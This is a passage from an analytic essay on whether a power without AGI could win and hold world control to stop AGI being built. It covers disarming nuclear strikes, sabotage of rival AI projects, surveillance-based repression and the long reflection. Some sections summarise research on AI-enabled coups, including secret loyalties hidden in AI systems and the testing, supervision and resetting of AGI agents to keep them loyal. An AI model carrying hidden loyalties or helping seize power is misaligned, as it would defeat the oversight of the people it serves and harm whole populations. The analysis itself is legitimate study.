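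Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, water blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors to find them, but the defender could use decoys and jamming, and sabotage sensors in contested waters. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed one submarine would fail. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

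Road-mobile launchers, which Russia and China both have, are more exposed. AI is good at finding a vehicle in a vast collection of images, and even partial success would shrink the area an attacker had to hit. But Lalwani points out that the defender can hang netting over roads and deploy fake launchers. These countermeasures are cheap and don't require AI as good as the rival's.

Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a missile defence system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Decoys usually cost much less than the interceptors used against them.

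Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least certain about command networks. AI might find flaws that let an attacker delay a rival's response. But nuclear states put some command bunkers about 700 metres underground and use several separate networks. British submarines also carry a letter from the prime minister that may contain instructions to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country and its government.

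Nobody can test a complete disarming attack in advance, whichever of these methods it uses. If advisers told an American president that an AI had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, attacking would mean risking the country on a claim that nobody could fully check. AI could make such claims even less trustworthy. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the view of Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" by improving military deception. Better deception would mainly help the defender, who has weapons to hide.

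Strategists disagree about whether an attack must destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons to be useful. Winter-Levy explains that many academics think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remainder could still devastate the United States. American policy has long reflected the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If so, even an imperfect ability to disarm a rival could make threats against it more credible. How close an advantage comes to being decisive therefore depends partly on how many deaths a leader would accept, and a group that wanted power in order to protect humanity should accept very few.

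### The case that AI could break the stalemate

Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. In his view, such strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. AI could do much of the design and engineering work and cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading country could then deploy large numbers of satellites to search for submarines and launchers, and put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit to shoot down any missiles that survived.

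The important number is how much a defender must spend to neutralise each additional weapon. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins the competition. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the side building interceptors would win instead.

But the fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a factor of a hundred. The factor of ten that Pimpale predicts would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and even that looks optimistic on his own figures. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending at two American rocket companies, and sales and administration another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The saving could be larger, because the rest of their spending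 includes other office work and the parts they buy would also get cheaper. But they would still have to pay for materials, factories and manual work, and Pimpale's forecast doesn't rely on better robots.

The deeper difficulty is that satellites and missile defences take years to build, and rivals would see them going up. The leader would have to stay well ahead in AI for all those years, because a rival with similar AI could also make its missiles and decoys more cheaply. Pimpale assumes a lasting gap, but if it closed within a year, as Turchin expects, the leader would lose its cost advantage before the weapons were ready.

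Pimpale is more convincing when he argues that AI could weaken the reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He cites research on missile accuracy by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press and suggests that much more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. A disarming attack might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and governments have started wars expecting tens of thousands of deaths.

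Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast jump in AI could create periods of danger. The danger depends on whether AI produces military advantage faster than other states can adapt. They point out that a vast network of underwater sensors would be visible, but rivals might not notice if a country suddenly became much better at analysing intelligence it already collected. This is close to Turchin's favourite route, and a system short of AGI could plausibly do it. However, governments are slow to adopt new tools and would want to test this one thoroughly before relying on it for their survival.

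Neither side can settle the question with data. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says that researchers lack the evidence for an empirical assessment because states have barely begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear forces. He also notes that developers would have to train early-warning systems on simulated nuclear attacks because there is no large record of real ones. Developers of an AI for planning a disarming strike would have the same problem.

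An AI that can't disarm anyone could still cause a nuclear war if rivals believed it could disarm them. Horowitz expects states to take more risks with AI if they are less sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A frightened government might let machines speed up its response, and a false alarm could then start a war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction.

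### Precedents

The closest precedent for a decisive lead is the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which did not bring the world under one authority. Several American hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. Pimpale writes that the idea of preventive war never got beyond a strategy exercise. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan.

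Winter-Levy thinks American leaders held back because they didn't want another war or the blame for starting one, and doubted that the public would tolerate it. Eisenhower later rejected the idea of such a war, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The case shows that a country can be the only one with an extraordinary weapon for four years, and have people at home who advocate using it, without taking over the world. It doesn't show that a decisive lead is harmless, because Grace's readers disagreed about whether the American lead was large enough to be decisive.

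A group that sought power to stop dangerous AI might be less restrained than the Americans were, but it would have less time than they did if Turchin is right about the length of the lead.

Other precedents favour the attacker. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues from historical cases that one project could win a decisive advantage without a sudden jump in ability, though he says this is at best one argument among many. In 2020 he discussed the conquests of Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque in the early sixteenth century. Each led a small European force with a modest technological advantage and seized control of large territories or trade routes within a few years.

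These cases are good evidence that a conqueror need not start with most of the world's resources or with technology centuries ahead. A system short of AGI might give its owners a comparable edge in weapons, information and diplomacy. But Cortés and Pizarro also relied on local allies and European diseases, and their opponents had little idea what they were facing. Modern states watch each other's AI closely, and a nuclear power could strike back at any attacker's homeland, which the Aztecs couldn't do to Spain. The conquests also left Spain and Portugal as rivals, so they didn't bring the world under one authority.

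### Cyber tests and the length of the lead

Cyber ability is the item on Turchin's list that researchers can measure most easily. They use *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks on which people or machines practise attacks, to test whether a model can complete a long intrusion without human help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on such ranges in 2026. Incidents that year showed that AI agents can also break into real organisations.

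But a state's nuclear command system differs from a range or a company's network. Its design is secret, so nobody can build an accurate copy to practise on. Winter-Levy says a simulation would be only as good as the attacker's limited knowledge of the target. He also expects states to defend these networks better than almost any others, using their own AI as well as patches and backups. An attacker who had to stay inside for months would risk discovery, and the victim might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. Most importantly, the attacker would have to succeed against every relevant system at the same time, and a high average score on separate tests is weak evidence that it could.

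Pimpale cites the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws, but thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a rival's launch-on-warning system outright. The attacker might instead delay the system or make the rival trust it less. That could help an attack that was already close to success for other reasons, but it might also lead a nervous rival to launch early.

The length of the lead matters at least as much as the ability itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates that openly released models trail the best ones by about four months. Scher and colleagues similarly estimated that the nearest Chinese company would take six months to catch up if American companies stopped. If these estimates are roughly right, a company with the best model has less time than Turchin allows, and far less than anyone would need to build a missile shield.

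Such estimates could understate the lead because they compare the quality of models but not how many copies each side can run. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a nation's power will depend on its supply of AI chips as well as on the capability of its AI. A country with an equally good model but fewer chips could therefore do much less with it.

The estimates also can't include secret government systems. One of Turchin's readers, who used to work in cryptography, said that people in the field generally thought the US National Security Agency was 20 to 30 years ahead of public research. The reader saw no reason to think the agency had a similar lead in AI, because it mainly recruited pure mathematicians rather than the engineers and programmers needed for AI. That was in 2018. A government could now use a company's best model before its public release,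 which would add months to the government's lead, but probably not decades.

A few months might be enough to exploit better intelligence analysis or a newly discovered flaw in a rival's networks, because both depend mostly on software. But a few months would rarely be enough to build a new arsenal, train people to use it and persuade a government to go to war.

### Would rivals sabotage the attempt?

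Rivals might act before they know whether a lead is decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state making a bid for dominance through AI should expect others to disable its project. Rivals would have reason to do so because the state could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps force them to obey it. The researchers call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

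Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a rival could escalate its response. It would begin by spying, then secretly interfere with the AI's training. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally missile attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile attacks are unlikely to be necessary. They expect sabotage to be much easier than protection. For instance, an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

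Scher and colleagues would authorise similar attacks by treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks already exists and states only have to recognise it. They would make the standoff safer by agreeing what each side would treat as an escalation, placing data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections to prevent mistaken attacks on harmless projects. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

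If they are right, it would be very hard for any great power to win control of the world openly, with or without AGI. But their argument has several weak points. Pimpale warns that sabotage works only if it comes early. Once the leader has trained a sufficiently capable AI, damaging the next training run won't take that AI away. The most extreme attacks, on data centres or researchers, would probably start a war. A rival would also have to act early, when it would be least sure that the project was dangerous.

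Winter-Levy and Lalwani question whether AI would bring the kind of dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. The American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries can't force its government to give up what it values most. If a nuclear power expects to keep its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, it has less reason to risk a war by attacking a rival's data centre. So the threat of sabotage is most credible when leaders believe that AI will soon be able to disarm them, which is also when a crisis would be most dangerous.

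MAIM is also better suited to stopping a huge project to build superintelligence than a system short of AGI. Satellites can detect an enormous new data centre, but not an improvement in the software that an intelligence agency uses to analyse its own files. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to disable only destabilising projects and spare consumer services, but a single broad model could be both, serving millions of ordinary customers while also helping military planners.

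This makes a quiet lead in intelligence gathering the most promising route for a limited system, but such a lead is hard to turn into control. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while secret. A state can make threats with the first kind, but the second is useless unless it attacks. Turchin hopes that the leader could make its enemies surrender and accept inspections without a war, though he admits that it might first have to show that it can disarm them. If its power depended on secret access to their networks, they would learn from the demonstration what to repair. The leader would therefore have to choose between giving away its advantage and launching an attack that nobody had been able to test.

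## Whether world-wide control could be kept without AGI

A group has to keep control of the world every year after winning it, so a risk too small to matter during the takeover can become serious over a long rule. If a world authority has a 1% chance of falling in any given year, it has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, but only a 13% chance of lasting the 200 years that Goertzel allowed his AI Nanny. For a 90% chance of lasting 200 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.05%. These figures are only an illustration, because real risks rise and fall.

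Keeping control also takes different abilities from winning it. A secret flaw in a rival's launch network could decide a war but be worthless once the rival has surrendered. To keep control, a ruler needs police and officials who obey, successors who share the regime's aims, and a way to notice new opponents while they are still weak.

A regime can end because outside rivals defeat it, the population revolts, or the elite splits. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years before it lost a war. A regime can also end when a leader dies and the successor wants something different, or when the people in charge slowly change their aims. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives a similar list. A system short of AGI would help a regime survive some of these threats much more than others.

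| Threat | What a system short of AGI could do | What it would leave to people |
|---|---|---|
| Outside rivals | Watch for new ones, once the old ones have lost | Dealing with breakaway regions and secret projects |
| Revolt | Identify and track opponents | Making arrests, using force, offering concessions |
| Elite splits | Monitor officials and do some of their work | Commanding the police, the army and the AI itself |
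| Succession | Keep a record of what the last leader wanted | Choosing the next leader, and leading |
| Slow change of aims | Store the founding rules exactly | Applying the rules to new cases |

### Why a world regime might outlast earlier ones

The best-known argument that a world regime could last does not depend on AI. The economist Bryan Caplan made it in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), having summarised it earlier on Econlib (2005). He thinks that a totalitarian regime lasts if each generation of leaders hands power to people who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn about them, or it will fall dangerously behind. Some of them then see that people elsewhere are richer and happier, and lose faith. In his view, this happened to members of the Soviet Communist Party.

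A world government would remove the dilemma. It could keep its future leaders ignorant of any alternative and, with no competitors, stagnate without falling behind. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are, politically, movement towards world government and, technologically, anything that helps solve the problem of succession. Surveillance could help by exposing doubters before they reach the top, and medicine could help by keeping a leader alive.

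Finnveden and colleagues mention some evidence that succession matters less than this. Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. But most dictators face coups, wars and revolts, which may remove them long before old age does. A world regime that had dealt with those threats would have more to gain from a leader who never died. Caplan is also concerned with whether an ideology survives, since a leader's successor can abandon it even if the regime stays in place.

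In another Econlib (2008) post, Caplan quotes his own estimate, which he calls a guess, that a world totalitarian government has a 5% chance of emerging within the next thousand years and then lasting at least a thousand more. The estimate covers every future he can imagine, including those with AGI, so we can't infer from it how a more limited system would do. The law professor Ilya Somin, who cites Caplan's argument with approval, assumes that a world government already exists and puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at "far less than 50%". Both men think that even a small chance should worry people who propose world government as a defence against other catastrophes.

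Caplan's argument is a good reason to think that a world regime could keep control without AGI. It is less useful to anyone who wants a temporary guardian, because the regime he describes survives by keeping its future leaders away from rival ideas. An authority that held power so that humanity could deliberate freely would lose that protection, because it would have to let those ideas circulate, including the idea that someone else should be in charge.

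### What facial recognition did to unrest in China

The real evidence about narrow AI concerns the threat of revolt. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether Chinese authorities buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether it works. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 that public security agencies, such as police departments, had signed with facial-recognition firms. In 2018, one police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

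The researchers tracked prefectures, the administrative level below the province, quarterly. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its purchases of public security AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and much more after it, which suggests that officials were reacting to events. Because something else, such as a booming local economy, might still have caused both, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

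A simple comparison would make the AI look less effective than it was, because places with more unrest buy more of it. The researchers therefore used the weather again, testing whether conditions that usually bring people onto the streets had less effect in prefectures that had already bought a lot of AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect by about a quarter. The evidence for this figure is fairly weak, since the baseline result is significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the 5% level with a control for population. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, one standard deviation more of the two combined cut the effect by at least half. Cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest.

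Beraja and colleagues also checked AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks. It had no detectable effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology. However, in average weather, prefectures with more cameras and AI had more unrest. This may only mean that police buy equipment where they expect trouble, but it suggests that the purchases, unlike the weather, were not close to random.

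The study is strong evidence that a system far short of AGI can help a government control its population. It is less clear how much the result applies to a world regime, because the study measured ordinary local unrest, and a government can have far fewer protests without being any safer from a mutiny. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's stability mainly to AI. The Chinese state already had a disciplined party, a large police force and control of the media when it began buying these systems. A new world authority would need the same things in countries that had just lost their independence, where soldiers and police might side with the protesters.

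Opponents of a world authority, unlike opponents of the Chinese government, would have no foreign country to flee to or get help from. The authority could also use much better AI than Chinese police had in 2019. But its opponents might have better AI too, and quarterly data on protests can't show which side would gain more over several decades.

The study also found that public security contracts spur AI development, which is a problem for a guardian. AI firms produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, within two years of their first contract from a public security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest. Some of these products were for ordinary commercial customers, and the firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's spending improves AI. An authority that exists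 to hold AI back would therefore be funding the progress it is trying to stop whenever it bought AI to keep order. The new products were mostly small improvements, so they wouldn't lead straight to AGI. But an authority that kept upgrading its police systems would need exceptions to its own research ban, and people could exploit those exceptions.

### Ruling with fewer people

A hostile army is usually more dangerous to a ruler than a hostile crowd. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish rebellions that a regime's essential supporters start or allow from rebellions that succeed despite those supporters' resistance. Better weapons and surveillance help a ruler against the second kind, but they do little to stop supporters from rebelling or standing aside as long as the ruler needs people to carry the weapons and read the reports.

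Traditionally, even a dictator needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove that dependence. The leaders of a government or army could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to them. An AI's developers could build in a secret loyalty to themselves, which would stay hidden until the army relied on the system. Or a small group could keep for itself an AI far better than people at strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking. The group might, for instance, use it to disable or take over enough autonomous military machines to decide a constitutional crisis.

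These scenarios mostly involve AI more broadly capable than people, which would be AGI or beyond. But rulers' dependence on people starts to weaken well before that. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. So a narrow system already lets fewer people watch more of the population. A broad system below AGI could also take over much of the government's office work, such as reading reports, drafting orders and checking whether officials had carried them out.

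A ruler with a system short of AGI would need fewer loyal people, but would still need some. People would have to guard buildings, repair machines, make arrests and deal with the cases the AI got wrong. They could strike or change sides, and the ruler couldn't dismiss them all. To do without them, the ruler would need AI able to do every job essential to the regime's survival, as well as robots for the physical work.

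Relying on fewer people doesn't always make a regime safer. If it depends on two thousand people instead of two million, it can pay them better and watch them more closely, but each of them can also do more harm. The most dangerous would be the engineers who run the surveillance system, because they could hide a conspiracy from it. The methods in *AI-Enabled Coups* would also work against a world authority. If the authority used the same software everywhere, one hidden loyalty in it or one successful hack could bring down the whole regime. Finnveden and colleagues are otherwise confident that a dominant institution could hold off its opponents, but cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control it would need.

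### What AGI would add

Claims that a regime could last almost forever used to have little support. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, has argued that this may be the most important century, partly because advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he admitted that his discussion of such stability was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no in-depth technical report supported it.

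Finnveden and colleagues claim that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI, and gave it the power to defend itself, it could pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They say little about how likely anyone is to set up such an institution. Some steps in their argument depend on AGI much more than others.

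The institution first has to preserve its goals. Computers can do this almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of an error at some point, the chance that most copies are wrong is 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. An institution could also spread its copies around the world so that no local disaster could destroy them all. A world authority could therefore preserve its founding charter with existing computers, without AGI.

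But someone has to interpret a charter. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about moral problems created by new technology, because they didn't write down enough of their views. An AGI could spend a long time learning exactly what the founders meant, and the institution could then store that AGI. Whenever a difficult case arose, the institution could start up fresh copies, explain the facts to each in a different order, and compare their judgments.

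Without AGI, people have to interpret the charter, perhaps with advice from a more limited system, and their views will change over time. A rule against training runs above a certain size is far easier to preserve through these changes than an instruction to govern wisely, so drift would affect an authority with one narrow task less than one with an ideology. But even a narrow rule needs revising if the size of a dangerous training run changes.

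The institution must next ensure that its agents carry out its goals. Human officials also care about their own survival and status. The institution could test an AGI in thousands of simulated crises, have other copies supervise it, and regularly reset it to a previously tested state. This assumes that someone has solved alignment, at least for AI of about human level. Finnveden and colleagues expect that to be easier than aligning a superintelligence, especially for an institution with no competitors, which could use slow and expensive methods.

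Testing and resetting would also work on systems weaker than AGI. But narrow systems, which are the easiest to trust, would leave people to do nearly everything else. Relying on the loyalty of today's broad systems would be rash after the intrusions of summer 2026.

AGI would also remove the need for succession, because it doesn't age and nobody could assassinate it if copies existed in many places. An authority under human leaders who served about 15 years each would change hands 13 times in 200 years. If each new leader had a 95% chance of sharing the founders' aims, there would be only a 51% chance that all 13 shared them. A council that replaced its members one at a time would avoid abrupt changes, but its aims could still shift gradually. Medicine might eventually keep leaders alive for much longer even without AGI, though Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AGI might speed this up.

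AGI makes less difference to suppressing opponents than one might expect. In the most extreme surveillance scenario that Finnveden and colleagues consider, one loyal AGI watches each person. They cite a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for eight AI chips that together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion would cost about $700 trillion, several times world GDP. Computing power has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade, so the cost could fall a long way. They also think that a dominant institution could manage with far less surveillance. Still, Bostrom's estimate for his High-tech Panopticon, which uses only narrow AI and human officers, was $140 per person. An AGI might recognise a dangerous plan that a simpler program would miss, but a regime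 could start watching everyone before AGI existed.

A regime without AGI would therefore lack a reliable interpreter, a fully loyal workforce and a leader who never dies. Any one of these gaps would probably end the regime within a million years, though it might survive all of them for 30 years, as many ordinary governments have. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that AI well below human level in some areas, or the right combination of other technologies, could be enough for extreme stability. They don't work out that case, and the problem of succession makes such stability hard to believe over very long periods.

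They also note that an institution could start out stable enough to last only a few decades and use that time to secure the next few hundred years. This would be awkward for an authority set up to prevent AGI, because the most effective way to make itself more secure would be to build an AGI of its own. Its leaders would be most tempted to do so when they doubted their successors or feared a coup, which is also when they would be least likely to build it carefully.

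### Keeping AGI from being built

The most dangerous rival to a world authority would be a secret project that built AGI. Such a project becomes easier to hide every year, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable AI with less computation.

Suppose that someone could train an AGI today with 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody knows the real figure, and it may be much higher. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the computation needed after *t* years is 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ FLOP, which falls to about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP after ten years. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume for their treaty, the original run would take 10,000 H100 chips almost four months. Ten years later, a single H100 could complete the equivalent run in 19 days.

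After about four years, the run would fall below the limit at which their draft bans training, and after a little over eight years, below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring. The authority could lower both limits, but it would then have to inspect far more machines. Even if an AGI required a hundred times as much computation today as the example assumes, the secret project would reach each of these points only about four years later.

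Threefold a year is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The uncertainty range was roughly five to 14 months, which makes an enormous difference over a decade.

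| Time for the computation needed to halve | Improvement per year | FLOP needed after ten years | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 2.6 × 10²³ | 8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 34 days |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 19 days |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ | under 2 hours |

Later work suggests that such figures may exaggerate the danger from small projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains came from changes that help larger training runs more, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress for small models had been far slower. A secret project would be small, so it might gain much less than threefold a year. There may also be a minimum amount of computation below which no algorithm can produce an AGI, in which case the steady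 fall in the table would eventually stop.

A research ban could also slow the fall. Finding better algorithms takes skilled people, many chips for experiments, and shared results, and a world authority could restrict all of these. Nobody has tried a ban on this scale, so any estimate of its effect is a guess. If it slowed progress from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, the example run would take 35 years instead of eight to fall below the monitoring level, which might be long enough for a useful pause.

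Even under a ban, researchers would remember what they had learned, and others would have copies of earlier papers and models. Someone with a copy of a strong model wouldn't have to start from nothing. The authority would also struggle to detect a few people looking for a different design on ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues concede for their treaty.

Cheaper chips would make control harder still. If computing power became between 6 and 300 times cheaper over the same decade, and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a run that costs $100 million today would cost between $6 and $280. The authority has a better chance of limiting chips than of stopping algorithmic progress, because it can close a chip factory far more easily than it can suppress an idea. An authority with real control over the few countries that make advanced chips could limit production, confiscate large private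 stocks and keep its own chips in a few guarded centres, without needing a rival superpower's consent. The number of unregistered chips would then shrink as old ones failed.

An authority without AGI could plausibly keep others from building AGI for some years, and perhaps for a few decades if it controlled the chips and its research ban worked. After that, the authority might have to look for dangerous work on home computers, which would take a much broader detector. A system that could reliably read unfamiliar code and judge what its author was trying to build would probably be good at AI research itself.

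## What a safe period of deliberation would require

An authority that stopped everyone from building AGI for 30 years would only have supplied time. People could waste those years, or spend them under pressure to agree with whoever was in charge. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known account of what the time is for. Ord wants humanity to reach existential security first, then use a long reflection to work out what kind of future it wants, and only then take the large steps to bring it about.

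An existential risk, in Ord's sense, threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. *What is existential security?*, an EA Forum summary of this part of the book, quotes his distinction between preserving that potential by escaping immediate dangers and protecting it by building lasting safeguards. The total risk over the whole future has to stay small, though the risk in any one century needn't be zero.

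At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would survive another 100 centuries on average. If the risk began at 1% and then fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5%.

A temporary ban on AGI does only half of this job. It preserves humanity's potential while it lasts, but it gives no lasting protection if the race resumes as soon as the guardian leaves. The pause also has to produce something that keeps the risk low afterwards.

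Ord thinks people need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aims before each bold step that could lock in much of the future, such as genetically redesigning human biology. They don't have to finish moral philosophy before acting. He is also wary of a world government with a single point of control, because it could become totalitarian or lock in bad values. He guesses it would work better to have only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

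One objection to treating security and reflection as separate stages, given in the EA Forum's entry *Long reflection*, is that reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open often conflict, so it may make no sense to put one wholly before the other. A guardian AI illustrates the conflict, because installing one is already a major decision about how the world should be governed.

### Viatopia

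William MacAskill used to promote the long reflection alongside Ord, but now treats it as one version of a broader idea, viatopia. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he describes a viatopia as a waystation to a near-best future. He compares humanity to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but can see that a good education will keep options open.

*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a version of the essay with notes, defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome. A "best feasible" outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

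If the best feasible outcome is worth 1 and extinction 0, a society with a 60% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the second scores 0.6 and passes the formal test. The test therefore allows an alarmingly high risk of extinction, although MacAskill separately lists very low catastrophic risk among the things a viatopia might need. A perfectly safe society that is certain to settle for a future worth 0.3 fails, so a guardian that kept everyone alive in a mediocre world for ever would fail too.

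Utopianism is the policy of designing an ideal society and heading straight for it. MacAskill rejects it because, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, people have confidently described perfect societies that their descendants found dystopian, and he expects our descendants to judge our designs the same way. He also rejects the opposite policy of solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once. Someone would have to decide, for instance, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

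He would aim instead for what he calls societal primary goods, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war, which are useful whatever future people want. He adds conditions that help a society steer, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging debate so that better arguments win over time. One reader replied that hoping for a useful consensus is itself utopian, because most people are unwilling or unable to have such a discussion. People can agree on conditions more easily than on which future to aim for, but the reader has a point, since any rule for running debates will already favour some people over others.

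### Why competition distorts reflection

In 2021 Paul Christiano gave a different reason why people need a protected space to think. He distinguished deliberation, in which people learn, argue and work out what they want, from competition, in which they make money, run campaigns and fight wars. Competition pushes people to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first and to adopt whatever ideology spreads best. People who deliberate well hand a decision to an AI only when they trust its judgement more than their own, and adopt only views they believe.

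One remedy is for two rivals, Alice and Bob, to agree to pause their competition until they have settled what they want. But they would also have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later, and Christiano thinks this is too uncertain and distant to rely on. He prefers to "decouple" deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob keep competing, but through AI systems that earn money, fight and keep them safe, while they think at a comfortable pace. Once they know what they want, they tell their AIs how to use the influence they have gained.

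AIs that could run companies and wars against other AIs for decades would almost certainly be reliably aligned AGIs. A world that depends on systems short of AGI can't use this remedy and would need something much closer to the pause, with an authority suppressing at least the most dangerous kinds of competition.

Christiano is uneasy about removing competition altogether, because a community that judges evidence very badly normally loses influence to people who see the world more accurately. If everyone's share of the future were guaranteed, that community could spend vast resources on projects that nobody really likes. He suggests keeping some safe forms of competition, such as states trying to be the best place to live.

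Seven requirements for the period follow from the accounts of Ord, MacAskill and Christiano, and from worries about human judgement raised by Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy.

### Low risk and open options

The risk of catastrophe has to be low, because people have to survive to deliberate. A hidden AGI project would violate this requirement, as would a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Lukas Gloor, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), disagrees with those who think preventing extinction is enough because wiser descendants can sort out the rest. He argues that the worst futures will probably come from irreversible events that happen while careful thinkers aren't in control, rather than from such thinkers choosing badly. The risk of losing control of the process therefore has to be low too.

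A decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk is low, because even a 1% risk each year would leave about a 90% chance of such a decade. Inspectors would learn more from near misses, for example by counting the illegal training runs they found and recording how far each had got.

People also have to avoid irreversible commitments, because there is no point in thinking further about a mistake they can't undo. In one of the 2018 interviews that MichaelA collects, MacAskill says it would be reckless to tell a set of obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it, even though he sympathizes with the view that there are objective moral truths. Settling other star systems might also be such a commitment, because nobody could easily call the settlers back.

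For any large step, one can ask how hard it would be to reverse in 20 years, and who could then prevent the reversal. A law with an expiry date would be much easier to reverse than an army of loyal machines.

The requirement can't cover everything that matters, though. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* considers a treatment that stops ageing. It might change society irreversibly, but the commenter doubts that any government could fund research on Alzheimer's disease and yet, for a thousand years, forbid people to live past 120. Refusing the treatment is also irreversible for those who die without it. A rule against lock-in is much easier to defend for steps such as launching a superintelligence, which nobody needs to stay alive this year, than for medicine. But the two cases overlap, because many people hope a superintelligence would cure diseases.

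### Dissent and many live views

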